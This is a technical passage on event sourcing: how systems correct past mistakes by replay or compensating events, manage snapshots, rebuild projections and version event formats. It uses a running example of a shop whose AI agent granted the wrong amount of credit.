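So far, the replay has produced the same balance as a compensating event. The two can differ when a later event depends on the balance. Suppose the shop pays a 10% bonus on all credit at the end of the month, so event 4 raises the balance from 480 to 528. A compensating event that takes back 450 leaves 78. Replaying the log with the correct grant gives a balance of 30 before the bonus and 33 after it. The compensating event therefore leaves the customer with 45 too much, which is the bonus on the excess 450.

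Whether a replay corrects this error of 45 depends on how the developers wrote event 4. If it is "Bonus paid: 10%", `apply` calculates the bonus from the balance of 30, and the replay gives 33. If it is "Bonus paid: 48", the replay adds 48 to 30 and gives 78, which still includes the error. Correcting the second form requires re-execution, in which the program runs `decide` again on the original command with a balance of 30.

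Most of Fowler's events are of the first kind. In his shipping example, an event records that a ship has arrived, and the program works out the consequences for the cargo when it processes that event. Libraries built on the decider pattern work out many consequences before they write the event. This makes ordinary rebuilds more reliable, because later changes to the rules can't alter the recorded results, but it makes retroactive correction harder. As with the pay raise, developers can store both the rate and the amount.

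### Young's invalidated trade

In the Leanpub chapter, Young works through a retroactive correction in share trading. A small service listens for trades and appends events that record the firm's position (how many shares it holds and at what average price) and profits. The service matches each sale with the most recent purchase ("last in, first out").

| Trade | Shares | Price | Position afterwards | Profit |
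|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 100 | $88.90 | 100 at $88.90 | |
| Buy | 100 | $88.95 | 200 at $88.925 | |
| Sell | 100 | $88.98 | 100 at $88.90 | $3.00 |

The profit is 100 × ($88.98 − $88.95). Then a message arrives that the purchase at $88.95 is invalid. (One sentence in the chapter names the $88.90 purchase instead, but removing that one would leave the profit at $3.00.)

The service reads backwards through the position events until it finds the last time the position was zero or changed sign. No purchase from before that point can affect later matches, so the service replays the trades from there, skipping the invalid one. The sale now matches the purchase at $88.90, the profit is 100 × ($88.98 − $88.90) = $8.00, and the firm holds no shares.

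The service keeps its earlier results and appends an event that marks the position as invalidated, followed by the new positions and the new profit. A trader who asks why the profit changed can follow the links from the new events back to the invalidation. Young says that programs further along, such as the profit and loss report, need no recalculation logic of their own because they just listen for new events. They do need to handle the invalidation, because a report that added up all profit events would wrongly show $11.00.

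The firm could use the same procedure to change its accounting method from a past date. If it matched each sale with the oldest purchase instead, the original three trades would also give a profit of $8.00, but the firm would still hold 100 shares at $88.95.

### Bringing the correction into the live system

A program can rewind its live state and replay forwards, so that the live state becomes the correct branch. Alternatively, it can compute the correct branch in a separate copy and merge the differences into the live state. Merging lets people inspect the result before the live state changes, but the program has to find every difference between the two copies. Fowler suggests tracking which objects the events after the branch point have touched, so that the program compares only those.

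Oracle's payroll documentation describes a merge of this kind. When a change affects a pay period that the company has already processed, the program recalculates the period, compares the new results with the old ones, and adjusts the employee's earnings or deductions by the difference. TigerBeetle's *One for the Treble, Two for the Time* (2026) describes the same method for an append-only ledger, where a separate adjustments account records the other side of the entry.

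This method combines retroactive correction with compensation. The replay determines the amount to correct, and a compensating event applies it. In the bonus example, the live balance is 528 and the balance on the correct branch is 33, so the shop appends one event that subtracts 495. Staff working out that amount by hand would probably have got it wrong.

Fowler had rarely seen Retroactive Event in use, and says one reason is the work needed to prepare for it. A system needs event sourcing, plus either reversible events or a way to run a second copy, and adding these to an existing system is hard. He had seen the pattern used with accounts, and suggests limiting it to part of a system, or to the current week or month. Canopy's *Retroactive Event Processing* describes a commercial version for loans. If a borrower's payment fails after the program has counted it, the borrower may owe more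 interest and a late fee that the payment had seemed to prevent.

Interest, late fees and payroll suit retroactive correction because fixed rules produce most of the later entries. The programmer Kent Beck gives the example of a customer who reported moving house last year and now says the move was two years ago. The company has to undo two years of processing and redo it with the right address. He adds that the company may have made decisions in the meantime that it also needs to undo, and rules alone can't recompute those.

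### How much recomputation a correction takes

Demaine and colleagues studied how quickly a data structure can handle changes to its past updates. They treat history as a list of updates, each with a time. Insert(t, u) adds update u at time t, and Delete(t) removes the update at time t. A data structure is partially retroactive if it can make these changes and answer questions about the present, and fully retroactive if it can also answer questions about any past time.

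Rewinding works for any data structure that runs on an ordinary computer. To correct a mistake, the program reverses the r updates that came after it and then performs them again. If each update takes at most time T, the correction takes time proportional to r × T. Correcting a mistake followed by 10,000 events takes about 20,000 steps.

Some data structures can be corrected much faster than by replaying the log. Additions and subtractions give the same total in any order, and each has an inverse. The shop can therefore undo a past grant of 500 by subtracting 500 from the present balance, no matter how many grants and purchases have followed. This is why compensation and replay gave the same balance until the bonus made later events depend on it.

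Order matters much more in a priority queue, where the smallest item is always removed first. In one example, adding one item at the start of the history changes the result of every later removal. Demaine and colleagues found an efficient design for this case. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, its overhead is only O(log n) per operation, which grows very slowly with size. But the design is partially retroactive, so it gives the queue's present contents and not the changed result of each removal. A shop that had used the queue to decide which customer received which item would need those results to correct its deliveries.

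Demaine and colleagues proved that no general technique makes every data structure efficiently retroactive. Chung, Demaine and colleagues later proved "essentially optimal" lower bounds on the gap between a data structure and its partially retroactive version in *Lower Bounds on Retroactive Data Structures* (2022). Developers with complicated business rules should therefore expect to recompute everything after the mistake unless they can find a shortcut for those rules.

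The theory also assumes that every change to the past is valid. For example, a program may not delete an item's insertion if a later update removes that item. Removing event 2 from the shop's account breaks this condition, so a faster algorithm would not determine how to handle the −20.

### Decisions that relied on the mistake

The main objection to retroactive correction is about choices, and faster computation doesn't answer it. In the shop, it runs as follows:

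1. After the faulty grant, the customer decided to spend 120, and the log holds that decision as event 3.
2. The customer made the decision after reading an email about 500 of credit.
3. With an email about 50, the customer might have bought something else or nothing.
4. A replay reads event 3 from the log and does not ask the customer again.
5. So the replayed balance of 30 may not be the balance that would have existed without the mistake.

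The argument is valid, and the fourth premise is true by definition. Fowler concedes part of the point in *Parallel Model* (2005), where he imagines a programmer making a bad change to some code and says that a replay without that change shows what would have happened "to some extent". He also notes that if the new history contains an event that never happened, the log holds no responses to it from outside systems, and developers have to supply plausible ones.

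For many corrections, though, the conclusion matters little, because the owner isn't asking what would have happened. Young's trader might have kept the last 100 shares if the firm had known that it held only 100, but the sale took place, so the report should show the profit on the trades that stand. Likewise, a customer who was owed 150 and has taken goods worth 120 has 30 left in credit at the shop, whatever the customer might have bought instead.

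The objection matters more when someone also wants to reverse the later decisions. They then need to know which decisions relied on something that has changed. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe "non-oblivious" retroactivity, which helps with this. It puts queries on the timeline as well as updates, and after a change to the past it reports the first query whose answer is now different.

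To do this, the shop would have to store a record each time somebody looks at the account. A customer who saw a balance of 600 before buying would have seen 150 in the corrected history, so the program reports that reading. The program's own check on the purchase also read the balance, but it only tested whether 120 was available, which is true in both histories. An ordinary event log can't support this comparison for customers because it records changes but not readings.

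### Undo for an email server

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a system that records what users saw. It was built to help people who run email servers. An operator might, for example, set up a spam filter wrongly and lose mail until somebody notices. Restoring a backup would remove the bad filter but also lose all mail since the backup.

A program in front of the server intercepts each request, such as delivering, reading or deleting a message, and records it as one of 13 kinds of "verb". A verb stores what the user asked for, not what the server did, so it is closer to a command than to an event. To undo a problem, the system first rewinds the server's entire disk to a snapshot from before the problem. The operator then makes the repair, for example by changing the filter or replacing the operating system. Finally, the system sends the recorded requests to the repaired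 server in an order that preserves their effects. Brown and Patterson call this last step replay, but it re-executes the server's work while keeping the users' decisions unchanged.

After a repair, users may find that messages they have read are missing or different. Each verb that shows something to a user therefore stores a copy or a hash of the output, and the system compares it with the output from the replay. If the two differ, the system usually explains the change in a message to the user's mailbox, though it ignores differences that are only new messages.

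A user may also have acted on the old text. If someone deleted a message after reading it, and the repair changed its contents, the deletion may no longer make sense. The system can't determine which later requests relied on the message, so it treats as suspect every request whose result depends on whether it runs before or after the reading. Typically, only requests that destroy or overwrite data meet this test. The system cancels such a request and tells the user, who can make it again. This may cancel deletions that the user still wants, but it keeps data that would otherwise be lost.

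Brown and Patterson's system likewise leaves failed requests out of the replay if the user has already seen the failure. Suppose a user tries to create a folder with a forbidden name, sees an error, and chooses another name. If the repaired server allows the first name, repeating the old request would create a folder that the user no longer needs.

They tested the system with simulated mail traffic from 10,000 users:

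| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Added delay per session | 62 to 484 milliseconds |
| Log per 1,000 users per day | 0.45 GB |
| Rewind that can itself be undone | 590 seconds |
| Rewind that can't be undone | 8 seconds |
| Re-execution speed | 8.8 verbs per second |

The log size is an estimate that leaves out garbage data written by a bug. The system re-executed 8.8 verbs per second, only about 1.3 times the original traffic's peak rate of 6.7 per second. Half an hour of traffic at the peak rate would take about 23 minutes to re-execute, and a week of it more than five days. During that time, new deliveries wait and users can at most read their mail. Most of the delay came from opening and closing a connection for each verb, so a better design could be much faster. The experiments did not include human operators or users who had to make sense of the explanations in their mailboxes.

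### Re-executing only what changed

Repeating every request since a mistake is wasteful if most had nothing to do with it. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) addressed this with Retro, a system that repairs a Linux computer after a break-in. Retro records which programs read and wrote which files, and stores enough detail about each action to run it again.

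In the Retro paper's example, an attacker called Eve adds an account for herself to the computer's password file. An administrator then adds an account for Alice, who logs in. To undo Eve's change, Retro restores an earlier copy of the file and replaces her change with one that writes nothing. It then reruns the command that added Alice's account, because that command had read the file with Eve's entry in it. The login program had read the file too, but it used only Alice's entry. Retro repeats that lookup and gets the same entry as before, so it doesn't rerun the rest of the login.

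Comparing what each program actually used avoids a problem with simpler dependency tracking. An earlier system, Taser, treated anything an attack might have influenced as suspect. According to Kim and colleagues, it wrongly rolled back hundreds or thousands of files, and when its users exempted some files to prevent this, it missed parts of attacks.

Retro still can't repeat a person's choices. If a repair changes what a user saw in a terminal, Retro sends the user the differences. If it can't rerun an action, such as a connection to a server that no longer exists, and has no compensating action for it, it stops and prompts the administrator. Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks, and it repaired six without help. In two others, the user had to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and in the remaining two, the user had to redo some work by hand.

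Keeping such detailed records slows the computer and takes up storage. A website for submitting conference papers ran 35% slower and produced 4 GB of log a day, although the slowdown disappeared when Retro had a processor core to itself. Workloads that constantly call on the operating system, such as repeatedly compiling the Linux kernel, ran 89% to 127% slower and produced 100 to 150 GB a day. Retro can't undo an attack after the relevant logs have been deleted, and it relies on the attacker not having tampered with the logs or the core of the operating system. It also repairs only one computer at a time. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, 2012) extended the method to attacks that spread between machines, but reported only an early prototype.

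### When an agent made the later decision

An agent's decisions seem easier to repeat than a customer's, because its operators can run the model again. Suppose the shop reserves a premium membership for customers with more than 300 in credit. The day after the faulty grant, the agent reads a credit balance of 480 and offers the customer a membership. In the corrected history, the agent would have read a balance of 30.

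Retro could skip most of Alice's login because it could isolate the one entry that the login program used. Developers can't do this reliably for a language model, which receives its instructions, the conversation and the results of its tool calls together. If the balance changes, so does the model's input, and developers can't tell from the log whether the model relied on that figure. If the test requires identical inputs, every later model call with the old balance in its input counts as affected, even one that answered a question about delivery times.

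Running the model again on the corrected input gives a new decision, but not necessarily the one it would have made at the time. Repeated runs can still provide evidence of whether the mistake caused the offer. If the agent offers the membership in none of 20 runs with a balance of 30, and in all 20 with a balance of 480, the mistake very probably caused it. The operators would have to run these tests on a copy of the shop so that the agent doesn't make real offers. They would then have to decide what to do about a customer who may already have accepted the original offer.

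What an agent reads is easier to record than what a customer reads, because the result of each tool call passes through the software that runs the agent, and that software can store it. After a correction, the shop could recompute bonuses and other entries that follow from fixed rules, then compare each stored tool result with its corrected value. Staff would get a list of the agent's decisions that came after a changed result. The list would show the membership offer alongside the 480 that the agent read and the 30 that it should have read.

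## Snapshots and the time a rebuild takes

To correct a past mistake, a program has to return to an earlier state and recompute from there, which can take hours if the log is long. Suppose the shop's log has grown to 50 million events from all its customers. A program that applies 10,000 events a second needs 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, to rebuild everything from the first event.

Snapshots shorten this. The program stores each one with the position of the last event that it includes. To reach a target position, it loads the latest snapshot from at or before that position and applies only the events in between:

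```text
recovery time = load time + (events since the snapshot ÷ events applied per second)
```

If the shop saves a snapshot every million events, the program applies at most a million events, which takes up to 100 seconds. The time to load the snapshot depends on the size of the state and the speed of the storage. A 20 GB snapshot takes 40 seconds to load at 500 MB a second.

A rebuild can target a past state. Back-in-time debuggers, which let programmers step backwards through a program's run, do this by restoring the checkpoint before the chosen moment and replaying from there, according to *Asynchronous Snapshots of Actor Systems for Latency-Sensitive Applications* (2019).

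Dudycz, in *Snapshotting Strategies*, recommends keeping only the latest snapshot of each stream and letting the event store delete the older ones. This is enough for a program that only needs the present state. But if the shop's only snapshot dates from after the agent's grant, the program has to start from the first event to rebuild the state before the grant. A shop that wants to undo mistakes quickly has to keep some older snapshots.

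### How often to save a snapshot

Dudycz's *Snapshots in Event Sourcing* lists the common schedules for saving snapshots. A program can save one after every event, so that it never has to replay anything, but this adds a write to every change. It can save one every N events, which limits the replay to N events. It can also save one after a particular event, such as the end of a cashier's shift. Finally, it can save at fixed times, but a burst of activity between snapshots then leaves many events to replay.

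More frequent snapshots shorten recovery but add disk writes, as *Tidehunter* (2026) notes of its own storage engine. That engine limits the extra work by saving only the parts of its index that have changed enough. Styx, a system for cloud applications described in *Democratizing Scalable Cloud Applications* (2025), also saves only changes. In a test with a million keys and a snapshot every second, snapshots had almost no effect on its throughput. Styx recovered from a crash in about 2.5 seconds, including the time to detect the failure.

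Some systems avoid waiting for a rebuild after a crash by running spare copies. LMAX, a trading system that Fowler describes in *Memory Image* (2011), keeps several copies of its state in memory and switches to another if one fails. Spare copies don't help with an agent's mistake, because every copy applies the same events and ends up in the same wrong state.

### When a snapshot is no longer valid

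A snapshot is only a cache as long as the shop keeps the events that came before it. If the snapshot is missing, the program can read the whole stream and get the same answer more slowly. Once the shop deletes those events, the snapshot is the only record of that period, and replay can't correct a mistake in it.

A retroactive correction invalidates every snapshot that includes the corrected event. Suppose the shop saved the customer's balance of 480 after event 3, then appended event 4, which replaces the grant of 500 with one of 50. The saved balance still includes the wrong 500, so a program rebuilding the balance has to discard that snapshot and start from an earlier one, such as the 100 saved after event 1. A compensating event leaves the snapshot valid, because the program can load the 480 and subtract 450.

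In the shop's log of 50 million events, a mistake just after the 20-millionth leaves the snapshot at 20 million intact but makes the 30 later snapshots wrong. Rebuilding the current state from the intact snapshot means applying 30 million events, which takes 50 minutes. If the mistake is within the last million events, the rebuild takes at most 100 seconds. Snapshots therefore save much more time when the mistake is recent.

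The old snapshot is still the right one to load for checking what the agent could see before the correction. Staff can keep it for that purpose, as long as the program doesn't use it to compute current balances.

A change to `apply` can also make snapshots obsolete. In Dudycz's example, a cash register's snapshots hold only the number of transactions. When a new requirement calls for a list of the transactions, the program has to build the list from the events. If the shop changed how `apply` handles the month-end bonus, any snapshot that included a bonus might be wrong, but earlier ones would still be correct. A simple precaution is to store the version of `apply` with each snapshot and ignore snapshots from other versions, although the first rebuild after a change then takes the full 83 minutes.

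### One account or the whole shop

The shop rarely needs all 50 million events to find one balance, because the customer's own stream is enough. Dudycz imagines a bank customer who makes three transactions a day for 17 years, which comes to 18,615 events. At 10,000 events a second, the program would process them in under two seconds.

He therefore treats snapshots as a last resort and prefers shorter streams. A business can "close the books" at the end of each month and begin a new stream with the closing balance. This complicates undo, because a correction to January also changes the opening balance of every later month.

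An agent's own log is usually short too. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), which describes a toolkit for coding agents, reports replay times for 433 recorded conversations containing 39,870 events. The median conversation took 4.1 milliseconds to replay, and the longest, with 358 events, took 18.9 milliseconds. Recovering the longest conversation after a crash, which also involves searching for actions without a recorded result, took 32.1 milliseconds. A single call to a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds, so snapshots would save this kind of agent almost no time.

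Replay speed varies a lot between systems, so developers should measure their own. *Traceable World State* (2026) describes a log of a robot's surroundings that is designed to put integrity ahead of speed. Replaying 500 updates took 438 milliseconds, or about 1,100 updates a second. Writing them one at a time took 52 seconds, because each append took longer as the log grew.

The type of storage also affects how long a rebuild takes. *Transaction Log Based Application Error Recovery and Point In-Time Query* (2012) tested a method that uses a database's transaction log to restore individual pages of data to an earlier state. Queries about the past took 5 to 18 seconds with solid-state drives and 34 to 300 seconds with SAS disks.

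### Rebuilding a projection over all streams

The slow case is usually a projection that combines many streams, such as a dashboard of every customer's balance. The program has to read every relevant event and, in most designs, write the results to a database, which often takes longer than the reading. In the forum post *How do I improve?*, a developer reports an event store that handles 10,000 to 14,000 transactions a second and a projection that can't keep up with more than 750 events a second. At that rate, the shop's 50 million events would take about 18.5 hours.

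*CQRS replay performance tuning* (Van Buul, 2019) shows how much of this time developers can save. Van Buul works for the event-sourcing software company AxonIQ and tested its product on 10 million events from imaginary bank accounts. The projection listed the open accounts and their balances.

| Method | Events per second | Time for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| One event per database transaction | 260 | 10.7 hours |
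| Batches of 500 | about 4,000 | 42 minutes |
| Batches on eight threads | about 15,000 | 11 minutes |
| Combined updates within each batch | about 30,000 | under 6 minutes |

Batching helps because the program commits to the database once every 500 events instead of after each one. With eight threads, the program works on several accounts at once while keeping each account's events in order. The last step combines all of an account's changes within a batch into a single update, which requires code written for that projection. Van Buul points out that even at 1,000 events a second, a billion events would take more than 11 days.

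The 2026 blog post *Processing 11 million rows in minutes instead of hours* describes replaying 11 million recorded website visits. The first attempt replayed 30 events a second, so one projection would have taken more than four days. Removing an unnecessary sort raised the rate to 6,700 events a second. Further changes, including grouping many writes into one transaction, raised it to about 45,000, or roughly four minutes per projection.

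Some projections are harder to speed up. In *Live Replay*, the developer bavodaniels (2023) reports that replaying 23 million events for one table took three months, or about three events a second. That table was hard to optimise, and the team's other tables replayed much faster. The log had since grown to 150 million events, which would take over a year and a half to replay at the same rate.

These figures come from single systems with different hardware and projections, so they don't predict how long another company's rebuild will take. They show why a company should time a rebuild before it needs one. arc42 warns that the first projection rebuild attempted during an incident takes days. It recommends regular rebuilds and suggests a time limit for them.

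If a rebuild takes too long, people stop running it. Ecotone's *blue green deployments*, a guide for users of another event-sourcing library, describes teams that patch individual rows by hand until nobody trusts a rebuild, because it would erase the patches. If the shop did the same, it could no longer use its log for undo.

### Switching to the new projection

The simplest way to rebuild a projection is in place, by emptying its table and refilling it from the log. Until the rebuild finishes, users see missing or outdated data, and new events may not show up. In bavodaniels' system, an ordinary replay held back new changes until it had processed the old ones.

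The alternative, often called a blue/green deployment, is to build a second table beside the first. The old table still answers queries and receives new events while the program fills the new one from the log. Once the new table has caught up, the program sends queries to it instead, and the developers can delete the old one. FactCast's *Projection Bootstrapping* suggests comparing the two tables before the switch. After a correction, the shop should expect differences in the affected accounts, and a difference anywhere else would suggest an error in the rebuild.

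Catching up takes longer than the basic formula suggests, because new events arrive during the rebuild:

```text
catch-up time = events at the start ÷ (events applied per second − new events per second)
```

With 1,000 new events arriving each second, the shop's rebuild time rises from 83 minutes to about 93. If events arrive as fast as the program can apply them, the rebuild never catches up. Developers in *Detecting when a replay has finished in Axon 3.0* could not settle on a simple definition of "finished", since a projection that has caught up can fall behind again. A program can switch to the new table once it is within a set distance of the latest event.

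An in-place rebuild can also fail halfway. Dudycz (2026), in *Rebuilding Event-Driven Read Models in a safe and resilient way*, describes a rebuild of 1,000 events that holds a database lock to stop other code from updating the table. After event 500, the connection fails and the database releases the lock. The ordinary code then adds event 1,001 to a table that lacks events 501 to 1,000. To prevent this, he stores the status "rebuilding" and the last position processed in the database, where they survive the lost connection. Other code leaves the table alone until a rebuild has finished, and the next attempt can continue from event 500.

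### What an agent sees during a rebuild

Suppose the shop has replaced the wrong grant in the log and is rebuilding its dashboard when the agent looks up the customer's balance. If the shop keeps the old table in use while it builds a second one, the agent reads 480 and may offer the premium membership reserved for customers with more than 300 in credit. If the shop rebuilds the table in place and has reached only event 1, the agent reads 100. It may conclude that the instruction to grant 50 was never carried out, and grant it again.

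The shop can reduce this risk by having `decide` check the agent's commands against the customer's stream, as it does for purchases, rather than against the dashboard. ZITADEL, a system that manages user accounts, likewise reads the stored events before it carries out a command, for example to check whether a user is locked. In the shop, `decide` would get a balance of 30 after the correction and refuse a purchase of 120, whatever the dashboard showed. This check is quick because it reads only one stream. The membership offer would get the same protection if the agent had to make it through a command and `decide` enforced the limit of 300.

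If the agent also sends the stream position of the balance it read, the store's version check will reject any command based on a balance from before the correction. The check wouldn't catch a balance that was wrong because of a bug in the projection's code. Fixing the bug adds no event to the customer's stream, so the agent's position would still be current.

For actions that don't go through such a check, the agent has to wait until the rebuild finishes. Its balance tool could read Dudycz's "rebuilding" status and return an error instead of a balance. If the shop keeps the old table while building a new one, it would have to block reads of the old table too, at least for the affected accounts. Otherwise the agent could email the customer about a balance of 480 before the new table is up to date.

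## How changed event formats and code affect replay

Replaying old events rebuilds the old state only if the current program interprets them as the original program did. Developers change both the format of events and the code that reads them, so a shop could keep its log intact for five years, replay it, and get a different balance from the one it originally computed.

*An empirical characterization of event sourced systems and their schema evolution* (Overeem, Spoor and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 25 engineers about 19 systems. The engineers described five difficulties: changing the format of events, learning to think in events instead of current state, immature tools, slow rebuilds of projections, and privacy laws that require deletion. One engineer always builds new systems without event sourcing and converts them once the team understands the business well, because teams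 that are still learning keep redefining their events.

Format changes are hard partly because an event store usually contains no description of its events. That description is implicit in functions such as `decide` and `apply`, so a developer who edits those functions can make old events unreadable without changing the log.

The engineers used five tactics:

| Tactic | How it treats old events | Engineers | Main drawback |
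|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned events | The program keeps code for every version | 2 | Old versions clutter the business logic |
| Weak schema | The program ignores unknown fields and fills in missing ones | 11 | It can't handle every change |
| Upcasting | A converter updates each event as the program reads it | 12 | Reading slows down as converters pile up |
| In-place transformation | A script rewrites the stored events | 5 | A faulty script can destroy data |
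| Copy-and-transform | A script writes converted events to a new stream or store | 14 | Copying a large store takes a long time |

Overeem and colleagues advise developers to start with versioned events and weak schema, add upcasting when those aren't enough, and copy the log only when it becomes too slow or too hard to maintain. They reserve in-place transformation for systems that need no audit log. The engineers were volunteers, and 16 of them had three years of experience or less with event sourcing. The counts cover only which tactics this group had tried and don't measure how well each one works. Only two engineers had used versioned events, one of the tactics developers are advised to start with.

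Transforming stored events in place causes the same problem for undo as editing an event to hide a mistake, because staff can no longer see what the program originally recorded. One engineer compressed and encoded events before storing them to stop colleagues from editing them.

Copying the log keeps the original, but it can break references between events. Suppose the first event in the shop's log was "Credit granted and announced", and a script splits it into two events. The grant of 500 then moves from position 2 to position 3, so a correction that "reverses 2" now points to the announcement. Either the script has to update such references, or the events need permanent identifiers that don't depend on their position.

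### Upcasting a grant of credit

The shop's amounts have had no currency so far. When the shop starts selling in Ireland, its developers add one:

```text
version 1:  CreditGranted { amount: 500 }
version 2:  CreditGranted { amount: 500, currency: "EUR" }

upcast(v1) = v2 { amount: v1.amount, currency: "GBP" }
```

The converter labels every old grant as pounds, which is correct for grants made before the Irish launch. But if the developers released version 2 a month after the launch, and staff had meanwhile used version 1 to grant Irish customers credit in euros, the converter would turn a grant of 500 euros into one of 500 pounds. At 1.15 euros to the pound, the customer would gain about £65.

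The stored event still holds only the number 500, so the developers can replace the converter and rebuild. The new converter needs evidence of the right currency, such as an earlier event in the stream that records which site the customer joined. Looking up the customer's current country would give the wrong answer for anyone who has moved. If the log holds no evidence, the converter could supply "unknown", and staff would have to check those accounts.

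Young's *Versioning in an Event Sourced System* (2017) gives an example of a safer default. Version 2 of an event for deactivating a product requires a reason, so the converter adds "Before we cared about reason" to version 1 events. That text is clearly a placeholder, whereas an invented "GBP" looks the same as a recorded one.

Weak schema avoids a separate converter. When the program reads an event, it copies the fields it knows, ignores any others, and uses a default for fields that are missing. Developers therefore can't safely rename a field. If the shop renamed `amount` to `value` in its grants, the program would find no `value` in the old events and might use zero. The balance would then become 0 + 0 − 120 = −120, and `apply` would raise no error. Young recommends marking essential fields as required, so that the program stops when one is missing.

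During an upgrade, old and new versions of a program often run side by side. Some developers have the new program write each event in both formats, so that each program can read the format it knows. This works for new events, but during a replay, a new program that ignores the old format loses every event from before the upgrade, and one that converts the old format counts events from the upgrade period twice. Giving both copies the same identifier lets the program skip the duplicate, but Young recommends against writing both formats in event-sourced systems.

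### When the format stays the same but the meaning changes

Young gives the example of a thermostat that reports 27 degrees three times and then 80.6 degrees twice. A reader can't tell from the events alone whether the room became very hot or the thermostat switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

The shop could make the same mistake by switching `amount` from pounds to pence without changing the event's version. A grant of £50 would then be recorded as 5,000, just as a grant of £5,000 was before the switch. An upcaster chooses its conversion from the event's type and version, which are the same for both grants, so it can't distinguish them.

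The developers could convert by date instead, but every program that reads grants would need the same check. Dates also fail if the old and new programs ran side by side, because events from the same day could have either meaning. The build identifier from the hotel example would distinguish the two meanings if the shop had stored it with each event.

If the developers had introduced pence as version 3, the converter could have multiplied older amounts by 100. But some changes of meaning make conversion impossible. Suppose "Credit granted" used to cover both refunds and gifts, and the shop now uses it only for gifts, which expire after a year. If the old events don't record which grants were refunds, no converter can separate them, and a replay under the new rule would wrongly expire customers' refunds. Young's test is that a new version of an event must be convertible from the old one. If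 it isn't, it is a new kind of event and needs a new name.

### Changes to the code

In *Event Sourcing*, Fowler distinguishes three kinds of code change: new features, defect fixes and rules that vary by date. A new feature leaves earlier results valid. For example, if a shop started counting how much credit each staff member has granted, a replay would also produce totals for past years, provided the events recorded who granted the credit.

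A bug fix is meant to change the results of replaying earlier events. Suppose a bug made `apply` ignore every customer's first grant. After event 3, the agent would have read a balance of 500 − 120 = 380. Once the developers fix the bug, a replay to the same position gives 480. This is the customer's correct balance, but to find the balance the agent read, staff need the old version of `apply` or a stored copy of the tool's result.

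Rules that vary by date are harder, because old and new events need different treatment. Fowler's example is a charge of $10 before 18 November and $15 afterwards. He suggests that the program look up the rule that applied on the event's date. A correction may even need first the August rule as the company understood it in October, and then the August rule as the company understands it now. Fowler advises against building this unless it is really necessary.

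Young usually avoids the lookup by storing the result in the event, as with the exchange rate. In his example, sales tax rises from 18% to 19% on 1 January 2017. If `apply` calculates the tax, changing the rate also changes the tax on every earlier sale, so the tax on a $200 sale from June 2016 rises from $36 to $38. If the event stores the tax, it stays at $36 in every projection. He makes an exception for fields such as accounting, where a transaction may take effect on a different date from when the program accepts it.

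### Storing decisions as events

Storing the result also works for decisions. *Eventsourcing Patterns* (Verraes, 2019) describes a shop that gives a free hat to the buyer of every 1,000th teddy bear. The program could calculate the winners from the recorded purchases, but if the marketing department later changes the rule to every 750th purchase, applying the new rule to old purchases would produce different winners. Storing each win as an event preserves the original decision.

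After 3,000 purchases, the original rule has awarded hats for purchases 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. Replaying the same log with the new rule awards them for purchases 750, 1,500, 2,250 and 3,000. The new list omits two customers who received hats and includes three who didn't. If the program had stored each award as an event at the time, such as "Free hat awarded to Alice", a rebuild would show the hats the shop actually gave away.

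A stored decision can belong in the log even if it was wrong. Verraes notes that many problems come from trying to make a system look as if a bug never happened. However, a stored decision has the same drawback for retroactive correction as the stored bonus of 48.

His alternative is to record each release of the rules as an event, such as "version 7 deployed". A program can then recompute an old decision with the version in force at the time, as long as the shop keeps that version working. The shop could record both the decision, to show what happened, and the version, to work out what should have happened.

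### Prompts, models and tools as code

An agent's prompt, language model and tool definitions together fill much of the role that `decide` has in a conventional program. Changing any of them can change what the agent does next, but it doesn't affect a replay of the agent's past actions, so the shop can rebuild its balance years after the provider retires the model.

To re-execute ordinary software, the shop could keep version 7 and run it again, but it usually can't keep a copy of a model that runs on a provider's computers. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) warns that such models may change without notice even when they have version names. It recommends fixing the model identifier and logging it with every decision. The identifier won't bring back a retired model, though, so the log still needs to include the agent's decisions.

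Running an agent again may give different results even if the same model is still available. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, a report on a recorder for agent runs, calls a rerun "a new experiment, not a reproduction". *Chronicle* (2026) lists several reasons: models can give different outputs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice; tools read data that has since changed; and retries can alter the number of steps. According to *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), fixing the seed, the starting number for a random generator, doesn't guarantee exact repetition on either a remote service or a local computer.

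A useful experiment still needs a record of the original conditions. *Replayable Financial Agents* lists the task, model, prompt, tool definitions, stopping rule, state of the environment, and parser (the code that interprets the model's output). It also recommends recording both the settings the developers requested and those the program sent to the provider. The metadata on the shop's event 2 includes only a fingerprint of the prompt and tool descriptions. Staff can use the fingerprint to check whether the text has changed, but they can't recover the text from it, so the shop has to store the text too.

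Changes to tool definitions can cause the same trouble as changes to event formats. Suppose the shop changes its credit tool to take amounts in pence instead of pounds. Replaying the event "Credit granted: £500" still works. But if a program rebuilds the account by sending the agent's recorded tool call, `grant_credit(500)`, to the new tool, the tool grants £5.

Replay also needs the model's reply to each request. Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, examined 5,540 public logs of agent runs and considered stopping at each of 317,296 positions. The program could compute the state at every position. But at 36,251 of them, about 11%, the log contained a request to a model without its reply, so the run could not safely continue from there. A new call to the model might fill the gap, but it would not recover the original reply.

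### Testing a new model on old records

Developers can rerun an old case with a new model or prompt, using the recorded tool results instead of querying live systems, and compare the new conclusions with the original ones. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this mock replay.

Before switching models, the shop could give the new model the instruction "grant 50" with the account data that the old agent received. It should compare the amounts the two models request, since they may word the same correct decision differently. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* likewise recommends judging updates by whether the decision passes a validator rather than by text similarity.

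The method fails when the new model requests something the old one didn't, such as the customer's purchase history, and the log holds no result to return. The test needs a rule for such cases. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder ends a mocked replay with an error at any divergence. This is safer than supplying an unrelated result, but a better model can fail the test because it makes an extra check.

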